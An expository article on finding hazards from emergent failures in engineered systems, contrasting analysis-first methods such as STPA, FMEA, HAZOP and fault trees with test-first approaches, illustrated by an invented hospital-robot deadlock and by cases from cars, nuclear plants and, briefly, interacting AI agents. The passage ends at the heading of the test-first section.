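# Test-first and analysis-first approaches to identifying hazards from emergent failures

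## Hazards, emergent failures and the two approaches

Hazard identification is the part of safety engineering that works out how a system could cause harm, ideally before it does. The traditional method is to break the system into parts on paper, ask how each part might fail, and combine the answers. This works well for machines whose parts interact in a few well-understood ways. It works less well for systems full of software, automation and human operators, which sometimes cause harm even though every part does exactly what its specification requires. These cases are called emergent failures, and engineers look for them in two ways. They can reason from a model of the system before running it (analysis first), or run the system under increasing stress and explain whatever goes wrong (test first). Engineers use both approaches in nuclear power, aviation, automated driving, robotics and the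 newer field of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

### Basic terms

A *loss* is an outcome that must not happen, such as a death, an injury or major damage. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, also include the loss of anything else that stakeholders value, so a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information can count. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions around it are bad enough. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest town is. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the town, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. A state that the system needs in order to do its job is not a hazard. For example, an aircraft in flight could crash,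 but being in flight is not a hazard because aircraft are built to fly.

In a *component failure*, a part stops doing its job, as when a brake line leaks or a sensor goes dead. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) use "failure" only for the point at which a system no longer performs its intended function, and "fault" for the supposed cause.

A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour in a system with no broken part. The term comes from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2022) gives the example of a car whose automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway, though nothing in the car has broken. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

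A *risk control* is a change to design, operating limits, monitoring or procedure that makes a loss less likely or less severe. Examples include speed limits, alarms and rules for staff. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company might present one to a regulator.

Standards define some of these terms differently. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the car industry's definitions. In ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics, a hazard is a potential source of harm that comes from "malfunctioning" behaviour. ISO 21448 uses almost the same definition but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so it also covers a car that hurts someone while working as designed.

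### An invented example: robots at a fire door

In an invented example, a hospital runs a dozen delivery robots that carry meals, linen and medicines. Their specification requires each robot to stop when anything comes within one metre and to stay still until the space is clear. Three robots arrive at the same fire door within seconds of one another. Each comes within a metre of the other two, so all three stop. None can move until another has moved, and together they block the exit. Every robot meets its specification, since its sensors measure the distances correctly, its brakes work and its software applies the rule.

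The loss here is the death of a patient or nurse who cannot get out during a fire. The hazard is a group of robots blocking an exit route. A fire on that ward is the condition that would turn the hazard into a loss. The triggering condition is several robots arriving at the door at about the same time.

Robotaxis in San Francisco are a real parallel. Koopman and Widen report that the city's emergency responders counted at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the count later rose to 74 in the fire department's reports. Often there was no crash. A car that could not handle a situation safely would stop to avoid one, and might then block a fire engine. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents harmed a person, so they are hazards without a proven loss. Stopping when in doubt protects people in front of the car but can endanger someone several streets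 away who is waiting for an ambulance.

### What makes a failure emergent

An *emergent failure* is hazardous behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions although each part meets its specification. Leveson and Thomas have a very clean real case. A car rental company in the coastal part of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On a ferry, every parked car moves while its engine is off. The rental cars duly disabled themselves, their drivers could not get them ashore, and the ferry system stood still until someone found enough tow trucks. The device worked and so did the ferries. (The loss was a day's transport rather than a life, but the mechanism is the same.)

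Emergent failures are easiest to distinguish from failures caused by a broken part. A robot whose battery dies in front of the fire door creates the same hazard as the three deadlocked robots by blocking the exit, but the cause is in one machine and a new battery fixes it. Replacing one of the deadlocked robots would not resolve the deadlock, because the new robot would follow the same rule.

Rarity is separate from emergence, which concerns how something happens rather than how often. The three robots might meet at that door every day at noon. Kaloudi and Li, in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, list traffic jams among their examples, and those are common. Some events are both rare and emergent, such as the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to oddities in the market, created a feedback loop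 and erased about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, discuss the crash as an example of a rare, extreme event. It is emergent because of the feedback loop, and would be even if it happened weekly.

The line between an emergent failure and an ordinary design error is harder to draw. If a loaded robot needs a metre and a half to brake, the one-metre rule is wrong, and an engineer can discover that by measuring the braking distance of a single robot. An engineer could not discover the jam at the fire door by studying a single robot, however long they spent. The jam also results from a design error, but the error is in the design of the fleet.

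Some real accidents are borderline cases. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the touchdown sensors on them gave false signals. Engineers expected this effect, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines some 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas present this as an accident without a component failure. It can fairly be classed as emergent because the omission from the requirements caused harm only in combination with the early start, although one could also describe the accident as the result of a missing line in one document.

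Machine learning researchers use "emergent" in their own sense, as when Hendrycks and colleagues describe "spontaneously emergent capabilities", abilities that appear in a model although nobody programmed them in. Such an ability belongs to one component and may be welcome. It matters for hazard identification when it helps put the larger system into a hazardous state.

Not every triggering condition points to an emergent failure. The car that brakes for a road sign does so because of a weakness in one part, its perception. ISO uses a separate term, "multiple-point functional insufficiency", for a weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with weaknesses elsewhere. Emergent failures are more like this second kind.

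### Emergent, or not yet analysed?

A sceptic could argue that "emergent" failures are just failures nobody had analysed. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, Rushby asks "Emergent or just unexpected?" and answers that it is probably the latter. In his view, a behaviour is emergent only relative to the models people have, and stops being emergent once someone can explain it. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent in a model of individual cars. They follow from the model once it includes the rule that in heavy traffic a faster car cannot overtake a slower one and has to brake. More refined models even predict phantom jams, which are waves of stationary traffic with no obstruction at the front.

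This is largely right about how people use the word, but the definition above still holds because it doesn't mention surprise. It depends on the cause of the behaviour and on whether the parts met their specifications, both of which an investigator can check afterwards. People now understand what happened on the ferries, and it is still true that no car, device or ship had failed. The objection does remove any suggestion that emergent failures cannot, in principle, be analysed. Rushby himself accepts that it may be useful in complicated settings to treat them as a different kind of failure.

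Another weakness of the definition is that it depends on what the specifications happen to contain. If the hospital had written "never obstruct an exit" into each robot's specification, the jam would count as three robots breaking their specifications. Rushby describes how such gaps arise even in formally verified systems. Engineers prove that a design has properties P, Q and R, but it then fails in operation because it lacks a property S that nobody thought of. He calls properties like S unanticipated requirements. They can be hard to think of because they may involve concepts that describe the whole system rather than its components. For example, a robot's sensor produces distance readings, which don't indicate whether something is an exit.

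His other category is the unanticipated interaction, which he writes in the notation of formal logic:

- A‖B ⊢ P: components A and B, running together, guarantee property P.
- A‖C ⊢ Q: A and C, running together, guarantee property Q.
- A‖B‖C ⊬ P: with all three running, P no longer holds, because something C does disturbs what passes between A and B.

Each of the first two proofs is sound, and A, B and C all behave correctly, but the two proofs together do not prove that the three work correctly in combination. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. The robots show a simple version of the problem. Tests with one robot and one nurse would always end well, because the nurse steps aside and the robot drives on. But the guarantee that the robot soon moves again depends on an assumption about whoever it meets, and another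 robot does not satisfy that assumption.

The word "emergent" tends to blur the difference between behaviour that cannot in practice be predicted from the parts and behaviour that nobody tried to predict. The first kind is called *weak emergence*. The behaviour of the whole follows from the parts, but only a simulation can compute it, because no accurate description of the system is simpler than the system itself. According to the Engineering Professors Council's *Understanding emergence in complex engineering systems*, most emergent behaviour in engineering is of this kind, with traffic flow as the standard example. *Strong emergence*, in which the property of the whole cannot be reduced to the parts, matters more to philosophers of mind. Kaloudi and Li exclude it from their risk analysis, which covers only forms that are predictable at least in principle.

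Nobody tried to predict the jam at the fire door, though anyone could have done so in a minute by sketching three robots and a door and applying the one-metre rule. The ferry case looks similar, since a list of occasions on which a parked car moves would soon have included a ferry. A sketch cannot show how often forty robots will jam in a week of changing mealtimes, with beds in the corridors and a lift out of service, or whether a jam at one door sends the remaining robots off to jam the next. Answering those questions requires running the robots or a simulation of them. An investigator who calls a failure unpredictable should also report whether anyone tried to predict it.

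### The four classes of scenario in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four classes according to whether the engineers know of the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. The same scheme is easy to apply to the hospital.

| Class | Example from the invented hospital |
|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | A robot stops for a nurse, who walks past; the robot drives on |
| Known, hazardous | A robot stops in front of a hurrying emergency team in a narrow corridor; the engineers have this on their list |
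| Unknown, hazardous | Three robots meet at the fire door and block it |
| Unknown, not hazardous | Two robots meet at a laundry hatch and wait there until a porter moves one |

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) explains that the aim of ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), is to make the class of unknown, hazardous scenarios as small as possible. The draft that preceded the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), labels this class Area 3 and the known, hazardous scenarios Area 2. Scenarios move between classes as work goes on. The jam at the fire door is unknown and hazardous until someone derives it or sees it. It is then known and hazardous, and once a risk control works it becomes known and harmless.

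Both approaches aim to empty the unknown, hazardous class, but their tests cover different scenarios. In an analysis-first programme, engineers use analysis to move scenarios out of that class, and the tests then deal mainly with known, hazardous scenarios. In a test-first programme, engineers test unknown scenarios directly and learn only from the outcome whether a scenario was hazardous. In either kind of programme, engineers cannot easily tell how much they have left to find. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring the size of the set of hazardous scenarios.

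### The two approaches

In the *analysis-first approach*, engineers derive the hazards from a model of the system, then use tests to check the predictions and the controls. For the hospital, the model might be a drawing that shows which controller gives which commands. An analyst takes the command "stop" and asks where carrying it out would be dangerous. One answer is "in front of an exit", so the analyst adds that to the list of hazards and then asks how a robot could come to stop there. Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, look for hazards this way by examining the commands and feedback between controllers and what they control.

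In the *test-first approach*, engineers run the system, put it under stress and infer the hazards from what it does. They might start with two robots in an empty wing of the hospital, then add more, tighten the delivery times and close a lift. Eventually they find three robots motionless at the fire door. They work out the cause only after seeing this failure, and then ask what else the same cause could produce.

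Pure versions of either approach are hard to find. Leveson and Thomas include test cases among the outputs that STPA should produce. ISO 21448 has clauses on identifying hazards, evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and monitoring vehicles once customers are driving them, and engineers are expected to repeat these steps. Even the most open-ended test reflects some theory about what matters, because engineers have to choose what to vary, such as the number of robots. Analysts, in turn, usually base their models partly on failures that people have observed.

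A more useful way to distinguish programmes is by which activity determines the list of hazards. Engineers keep that list in a *hazard log*, a record of each known hazard with its causes, controls and status. In an analysis-first programme, they write most of the entries before the first serious test and use them to set the test cases and pass marks, a practice known as theory-led validation. If a test produces a hazard that is not in the log, they treat it as a gap in their model. In a test-first programme, engineers begin with a short or empty log and add most entries after observing something in a test run.

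## Analysis first: deriving hazards from a model of the system

To derive hazards before testing, analysts need a procedure that turns a description of the system into a list of ways it could cause harm. Fault tree analysis, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) date from the 1950s and 1960s, when most machines consisted of mechanical and electrical parts. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) appeared in 2002 and starts from commands instead of parts.

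### Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP

A *fault tree* begins with one event that must not happen, the top event, and works down to its causes. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, gives the example of two pumps that fill a tank. Either pump can do the job alone, so the tank runs short only if both fail. Each pump fails if any one of four basic events happens to it. With "+" for "or" and "×" for "and", the top event T is:

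T = (A1 + A2 + A3 + A4) × (B1 + B2 + B3 + B4)

Multiplying this out gives 16 pairs, such as A1 with B1. Each pair is a *minimal cut set*, a combination of basic events that is just sufficient to cause the top event. If the basic events are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 100, each pair has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tank runs short with a probability of about 16 in 10,000.

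This result depends heavily on the assumption that the failures are independent. Suppose A1 and B1 both stand for a loss of electricity, and the two pumps share a supply. One event then disables both pumps, and the probability rises to about 109 in 10,000, seven times the first figure. The analyst has to know about the shared supply already, because the arithmetic cannot reveal it. The analyst also has to choose the top event, and Teikari notes that the method offers no guidance on this. In the hospital, a tree for "exit blocked" would have branches for a flat battery and a seized brake. An analyst could add a branch for three working robots that meet at the door, but the procedure does not prompt this, because basic events are usually component failures, missed signals, human errors and the like.

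FMEA works upwards from a system's components. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, divide it into five steps. The analyst splits the system into components, assigns each one its function, lists how it could fail with the causes and effects, scores each failure, and proposes countermeasures. The score multiplies three ratings from 1 to 5, for severity of harm, probability and difficulty of detection. In their analysis of a car's collision avoidance system, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker posing as a measuring device scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 despite the same severity rating, and the researchers warn that the score can mislead in such cases.

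FMEA assumes that trouble starts with a malfunctioning part and that the analyst can consider one cause at a time. An FMEA of the delivery robots would have rows for the distance sensor, the brake, the battery and the radio. It would have no row for the jam at the fire door, because the stop rule that causes the jam is working correctly.

Engineers developed HAZOP for chemical plants. A team combines each flow in the design with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less", then asks what could cause each resulting deviation and what would follow. Analysts now also apply the method to functions of machines and software. *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, University of York guidance by Hawkins, describes a study of a lane-centring system for cars. The analysts applied seven guidewords, including "intermittent" and "not requested", to 24 functions and obtained 113 hazardous malfunctions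 from the 168 combinations.

HAZOP assumes that a system is safe when it works as its designers intended, and that harm comes from departures from that intention. Each robot at the fire door works as intended. A HAZOP team could still find the jam if it treated the deliveries through the door as a flow and asked about "no flow", but it would miss the jam if it examined the robots one at a time, as the manufacturer's engineers probably would.

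### STPA on the hospital robots

STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) describes a controller as having a *process model*, which is a stored picture of the state of the process, and a control algorithm, which uses that picture to select commands. If the picture is wrong or incomplete, the controller can give a dangerous command without malfunctioning.

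**Step 1: losses and hazards.** For the hospital, a short list might read:

- L-1: A patient, visitor or member of staff dies or suffers an injury.
- H-1: Robots block an exit route. [L-1]
- H-2: A moving robot is too close to a person to stop in time. [L-1]

The brackets link each hazard to the loss it could cause. The list can be very short even for a safety-critical system. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment of the Loviisa Nuclear Power*, analysed the backup cooling of a spent nuclear fuel pool with one loss, fuel melting, and two hazards: the water boils down to the top of the fuel, or something clogs a cooling channel.

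STPA does not generate these entries. *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat's contribution to the York guidance, suggests brainstorming with experts or using HAZOP to find them. An analyst who never thinks of exits will go through the remaining steps without H-1, just as a fault tree analyst may never draw the tree for a blocked exit.

In the second step, the analyst draws the **control structure**, which shows the controllers in order of authority, with commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows. In the hospital, a fleet server sends each robot a destination and a route. The robot's on-board controller sends "drive", "turn" and "stop" to the motors and brakes. The sensors send distance readings to the on-board controller, and the server receives positions and battery levels. The analyst should also look for missing arrows. This design has none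 between one robot and another, and none from the fire alarm to the server.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For "stop", sent from the on-board controller to the brakes, the answers might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller does not give "stop" when a person is in the robot's path [H-2] |
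| Given | The controller gives "stop" while the robot is in the fire doorway [H-1] |
| Mistimed | The controller gives "stop" too late for the robot to halt short of a person [H-2] |
| Held for the wrong duration | The controller holds "stop" in a doorway after the obstacle has gone [H-1] |

The unsafe control action that leads to the jam is a "stop" command given in the fire doorway. The robot's specification requires that command, so an analyst looking for broken robots would have no reason to question it.

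Listing the contexts for a command makes this step stricter. For example, two yes-or-no facts, whether a person is within a metre and whether the robot is in the fire doorway, give four contexts. The controller must give "stop" in an open corridor with a person nearby, but must not give it in the doorway with nobody nearby. In the doorway with a person nearby, giving the command leads to H-1 and withholding it leads to H-2, so no rule about "stop" can be safe there and the designers have to keep the robot out of that situation. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) observed that analysts had been applying STPA ad hoc and took up the need for more structure of this kind.

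**Step 4: causal scenarios.** The analyst now asks why a controller would give the unsafe command, and also why a safe command might not have its intended effect. Two scenarios for the fire door are:

- Three robots arrive at the door together and jam. Each one's process model contains the distance to the nearest object but no entry for "this object is another robot" and none for "this place is a fire doorway".
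- A porter sees the jam on the server's screen and sends one robot the command to leave. The command arrives, but the on-board stop rule has priority over it.

Koivisto's case includes a real example of a correct command that doesn't have its intended effect. An operator connects the backup water supply properly, but there is air in the pipe. During a severe accident nobody can reach the valve that would bleed the air out, so the pump runs on a mixture of air and water and breaks.

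Reversing the unsafe control action gives a first safety constraint, that a robot must not stop in a fire doorway. This is unworkable alone, because the robot may have to stop for a person who steps in front of it. A better version, based on the context list, is that a robot must not enter a fire doorway until the floor beyond is clear and no other robot has permission to enter. The server could enforce this by giving out one permission at a time.

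That adds a command, "grant entry", so the analyst goes back to step 2 and repeats the questions. If the server grants entry to two robots at once, the old jam returns. If a robot's battery dies while it holds the permission, no other robot can use the door. A visitor can still walk into the doorway after a robot has entered it, so the designers have to decide whether the robot should wait, back out slowly or call for help.

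### From constraints to test cases

Theory-led validation takes its test cases and pass marks from constraints like this one. An engineer might send between two and six robots to the fire door from both sides, with arrivals at most five seconds apart, and repeat this 200 times. The pass mark could be that no robot stands still in the doorway for more than three seconds in any run. A rule like this, which decides whether observed behaviour counts as a failure, is called a test oracle.

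Anyone can trace each of these tests back through the constraint and the unsafe control action to a hazard and a loss. Engineers can see from a failed run which control to look at, and two people who read the results will agree on whether the robots passed. Maintaining these links takes work, though. Koivisto found them hard to track when the control structure changed late in the analysis, and found an ordinary spreadsheet cumbersome for the job.

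The weakness is that engineers use the same model to choose both the conditions they vary and the quantities they measure. In the fire-door test, the robots waiting for permission might queue across the entrance to the lift that the emergency team uses. The engineers would still record 200 passes, because nobody was measuring access to the lift. An observant tester could notice the queue, but a test plan built from requirements usually doesn't give anyone the time or the task of watching for things that have no pass criterion.

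Lecture slides by Thomas (2018) show how thorough such testing can look. In the example, equipment should deploy only when sensors for wheel speed and weight on the wheels agree. The software requirements covered response time, tolerance of sensor failures and agreement between sensors, and the hardware had redundant sensors and computers. The tests followed the requirements closely. Engineers disabled one sensor or one computer at a time and confirmed that nothing deployed until several sensors agreed. According to Thomas, the problem lay in how the software design, the hardware design and the environment interacted, and was hard to find by examining any one of them. None of the listed tests included a wet runway. In a landing on a very wet one, the wheels could skid instead of spinning up. Every sensor would read correctly, the software would correctly wait, and the equipment would deploy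 late.

Thomas blames analysis that considers only failures. A better hazard analysis would have produced better tests, but only for what the analysis contained. In *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, a presentation to the US nuclear regulator, Thomas (2018) quotes Joseph Miller, who says that in his experience in the car industry, recalls rarely come from component failures. They typically come from missed requirements, requirements nobody verified, or missed interactions with a supplier. This is one person's experience, not a count of recalls. But if a requirement is missing, testers doing theory-led validation have no basis for writing the test.

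### The argument for analysing first

The argument for analysis first rests on three claims. Tests show only the cases that someone ran. Changes made early are cheap, and a paper analysis exposes nobody to danger. A systematic method covers whole classes of interaction rather than the single event covered by a test.

The claim about tests is true, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Suppose ten conditions in the hospital, such as the number of robots, the mealtime and the state of the lifts, have three settings each. They combine in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. At ten minutes a run, trying each combination once would take about 410 days of continuous testing. An analyst who realises that robots will jam in any doorway too narrow for them, whatever the mealtime, has dealt with thousands of those combinations in an afternoon.

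Analysis has a similar limit, however, because it covers only what the model includes. A real test run also brings in things nobody chose to include, such as a polished floor, a mirror on a trolley or a nurse who always props the door open. So the claim shows that testing alone is not enough, which few people would dispute, but gives little reason to put either activity first.

The claim about early changes makes sense. Adding the permission rule for doorways takes a paragraph in the specification before the hospital buys its robots, but new software on a dozen machines and another round of tests afterwards. Teikari quotes Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, who analysed a Japanese cargo spacecraft, as saying that designs are now so complex that waiting for a mature one before analysing its safety is impractical. Koivisto's experience is consistent with this. The owners of an existing plant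 probably cannot remove every scenario that STPA produces, and the method does not rank them by importance.

The argument for early analysis lacks a measurement of the money or time saved by finding hazards early. The comparisons described below count hazards and causes instead, and they mostly used existing designs. Early designs also change a lot, and Teikari warns that this can make even drawing the control structure difficult. Analysis exposes nobody to risk, but neither does simulation, so this advantage counts against early trials on a working ward but not against early testing in general.

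The claim about systematic coverage is the weakest of the three. Asking the same four questions about every command makes it harder for an analyst to overlook one. It can also produce a lot of material; Hawkins reports that STPA on the lane-centring system yielded more than 1,000 distinct causal factors. But the questions cover only what has been drawn in the control structure, so if the fire alarm is missing from it, none of them will be about the fire alarm.

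Step 4 is also less systematic than step 3. Hawkins calls the search for causal scenarios the most challenging part and says it relies heavily on engineering knowledge and experience. Thomas (2025), one of STPA's developers, seems to agree that the step needed work. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* sets goals for a new formal procedure, including guidance for newcomers who get stuck and a way to review scenarios for completeness and gaps. Koivisto adds that the number of scenarios depends heavily on how far the analyst merges similar causes. A higher count therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more thorough search.

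### What comparisons of the methods have found

Some of this can be checked by applying several methods to the same system. Teikari reviews several such comparisons, including one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, and one by Song on the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. These and two studies by other researchers represent the evidence reasonably well.

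| Study | System | Comparison | Result | Independent record of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulaman and colleagues | Forward collision avoidance in a car | STPA and FMEA, one analyst each | 22 hazards with STPA, 21 with FMEA | None |
| Koivisto | Backup cooling for a spent fuel pool at Loviisa, Finland | STPA against the plant's existing risk model | STPA covered all 40 failure modes and all 4 operator errors in the model | None |
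| Song, as told by Teikari | Shutdown System 1 at Darlington | STPA against an earlier FMEA | STPA gave more hazards and causes, none particularly significant | None |
| EPRI, as told by Teikari | A real nuclear reactor design | STPA, FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees, event trees and others | Only STPA led analysts to the scenario of a past accident | One event |

Sulaman and colleagues tried to keep their two analyses separate. One of them had already applied STPA to the braking system in an earlier study. A second, with long experience in industry, then carried out the FMEA from the same documents without seeing the STPA results. They judged afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time. They report that both methods found 13 of the hazards, STPA alone found 9 and FMEA alone found 8.

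Their own mapping of the two lists gives slightly different figures. Two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries, so the 13 shared FMEA entries match only 11 STPA hazards. That leaves 11 hazards, not 9, that only STPA found. The merged list then has 30 hazards, of which the STPA analyst missed 8 and the FMEA analyst missed 11. Neither method came close to finding them all, even though the researchers chose the system partly for its simplicity.

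The types of hazard were similar too. The FMEA analyst found many software errors, although proponents of STPA had said that older methods could not find them. About two of the hazards found only with STPA came from interactions between components, while none of those found only with FMEA did. STPA's developers would predict a difference in this direction, but that is very few hazards. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing messages. But only one person used each method, so a reader cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The study cites earlier work reporting that different analysts tend to reach different results from the same information. It also compared the two lists only with each other, so it could not reveal hazards that both analysts missed.

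Koivisto's narrower comparison at Loviisa covers the system that replaces water boiling away from the fuel pool if normal cooling fails. Operators open the valves by hand and start a pump. The existing risk model took its 40 failure modes from an FMEA of 27 components and its four operator errors from a separate analysis of human reliability. STPA covered both groups in one procedure and described the human errors more fully. The existing model, for example, used a single probability for an operator failing either to recognise that the system is needed or to operate it.

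Even so, Koivisto concludes that STPA seemed to offer little benefit for the added time. The experts he spoke to valued the control diagram most, because it combined many documents in one picture that people from different disciplines could discuss. His conclusion may not apply to more automated systems, because this one has no automated control and so offers few of the software interactions that STPA is supposed to catch. Also, comparing STPA with an existing list can show that STPA missed something on the list, but not whether anything it added is real.

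Unlike the other three, the EPRI comparison included a real event that the analysts did not know about. The event occurred in a nuclear reactor's high-pressure coolant injection system, in which a steam turbine drives a pump that sends water into the core. Thomas's slides for the nuclear regulator describe the event as involving no component failures. As far as the charts show, the turbine's speed controller received its enabling signal only after the steam valve was partly open, when the turbine was already speeding up. The analysts using STPA had flagged a command to open the governor valve further when the turbine was already running too fast, and had listed a late enabling signal as a possible cause.

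This is the best kind of evidence available, but there is very little of it. A method that finds only one in five such events would still pass a single trial 20 per cent of the time. Thomas's slide also lists the late signal among more than a dozen possible causes for the same command, and a fair score would consider how many of the others were worth an engineer's attention. Teikari's account relies on *STPA Primer*, a tutorial for the method, and Thomas is one of the method's developers, so the main descriptions of the success come from people with a stake in the method.

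The same concern applies to other favourable results. Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues reported that STPA found all the causes in the fault trees for the Japanese cargo spacecraft, plus others involving software and how the parts fitted together. Fleming, Leveson and colleagues found 19 safety requirements for a new air traffic procedure that were missing from the official analyses. These additions may well matter, but nobody in these comparisons checked them against later accidents. Sulaman and colleagues also point out that STPA's own developers made the earlier comparisons with older methods. In 2014 Teikari could find few applications that didn't directly involve Leveson or her students.

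STPA has spread a good deal since then. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists standards and guides that include it for cars, civil aircraft, defence and digital controls in nuclear plants. This adoption is evidence that engineers find the method usable, but not that it helps them find more of the hazards that later hurt people.

Researchers sponsored by EPRI concluded that no single method is enough for digital systems in nuclear plants. Williams and Clark (2019) therefore combine two methods in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power*, adding the unsafe control actions from STPA to a fault tree as extra events. For a hypothetical but realistic system that feeds water to steam generators, the ordinary fault tree had 36 minimal cut sets and the combined tree had 256. Of those 256, the original 36 involved only hardware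 failures, 120 mixed hardware failures with unsafe control actions, and 100 consisted of unsafe control actions alone.

Those 100 are the relevant ones for emergent failures because they describe ways to lose the system without any hardware failure. Williams and Clark attach no probabilities to them and don't specify what would cause each command, so they don't show that the plant is seven times as dangerous as the fault tree suggested. The combined tree also ruled out 8 of the 18 digital components, which appeared in no cut set for this hazard.

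A better comparison would not be hard to design. Sulaman and colleagues suggest giving each method to several teams of three or four analysts and building a benchmark list with help from more experienced analysts. Testing the methods against a list of twenty real failures hidden from the teams would be even more convincing. The EPRI comparison did this with only one.

### The dispute over interactions between systems

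STPA's developers say it applies broadly. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists interactions between systems among the causes it can help anticipate. The slides of a *UMich Aero Lecture* extend the approach to any emergent property of a system. Baumgart and Punnekkat disagree, describing STPA as suited to "static monolithic systems" and unable to deal with emergent behaviour in a system of systems, meaning a group of separately controlled machines that work together.

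The method was tried on a quarry where driverless haulers carry crushed rock from one crusher to another. A fleet control system assigns the haulers their missions, but a human operator can take one over by remote control, for instance to send it for repair. The operator requests control, the fleet system approves and tells the hauler to leave fleet supervision, and the remote control takes over. Applying the four questions of step 3 to these messages identified 15 unsafe control actions. In one of them, the fleet system releases a hauler when nobody has requested control, and the hauler can keep moving with no controller connected.

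They object that step 3 examines commands one at a time rather than in combination, and that the control structure omits the machines' states. An analyst may therefore overlook a case where a hauler and a fleet system hold conflicting information about who is in charge, or where a sequence of individually correct messages leaves every machine waiting for another.

That last case is the jam at the fire door. In step 3 of the worked example, the analyst identified "stop" in the doorway as unsafe without considering other robots. The analyst found the deadlock only at step 4, by happening to imagine three robots arriving together. So STPA led reliably to the hazard, but finding the mechanism depended on the analyst's imagination. Sometimes knowing the hazard is enough, since the permission rule prevents the jam however the robots come to meet. At other times the designers will fix the wrong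 thing. If they pictured only a robot that stops for a person, they might have it wait thirty seconds, reverse and try again. Three identical robots would then do this in unison and block the door again.

The quarry study probably understates what STPA can do, because it was a first brainstorm on a simplified case. Baumgart and Punnekkat attribute the release that nobody requested to a software fault or a transmission error, both of which are component failures. Koivisto notes that the STPA handbook warns against concentrating on single failures, because doing so reduces the method to FMEA. A fuller step 4 would include ways that correct behaviour could produce the same message. For example, an operator might request a hauler and then cancel, but the approval might go out before the cancellation arrives.

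Hawkins also reports that analysts have no systematic way to relate a controller's state to its commands, and suggests adding an analysis of state machines, which is not yet common practice. Baumgart and Punnekkat propose to fill this gap with *Petri nets*, diagrams in which tokens mark the current state and a step can happen only when the tokens it needs are available. In a simple net for the fire door, a token could stand for a free patch of floor. Each of the three robots holds one patch and needs a patch that another robot holds, so no step is possible. A computer can search for such dead ends without anyone having to imagine them first.

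The search takes much more computation as the fleet grows. If each robot can be in ten states, three robots have 1,000 joint states and twelve have a trillion. Analysts then have to simplify the model, and they may remove the detail that causes the hazard.

### Computer support and AI agents

Some recent work tries to reduce the labour. Shin, Kang and Park (2024), at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, report that real control systems are hard to model in practical detail and that parts of STPA can be inefficient. They propose computer support for the procedure and additions to the model. Koivisto suggests that software might generate suitable questions for the analyst at each step.

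Software is well suited to applying the four questions to every command, because the work is tedious and follows fixed rules. It is less clear how software would detect that the fire alarm is missing from the drawing. A language model could suggest hazards that the drawing leaves out, since its training data include descriptions of many other systems. But its list would need to be checked against real failures, as would lists from human analysts, most of which have never been checked this way.

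AI agents can also be the controllers in the model, because STPA does not depend on what a controller is made of. Suppose a company uses two agents in its data centre. One shuts down idle machines to save electricity, and the other moves long calculations onto idle machines. The command "shut down" becomes an unsafe control action if the first agent gives it to a machine while the second is moving a calculation there. This can happen without either agent malfunctioning if the first relies on a list of idle machines that is five minutes old.

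Step 4 is harder here than in the hospital. An analyst can read the robot's stop rule in a line of code, but the behaviour of an agent built on a language model does not follow from any written rule. The analyst can list the information the agent needs before it shuts down a machine, but cannot confirm from the design that the agent will always use it. A cautious analyst will assume that the agent could give the shutdown command in any context, and will put the safety constraint outside the agent. In the data centre, each machine could reject the command while a transfer to it is open.

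## Test first: finding hazards by running the system

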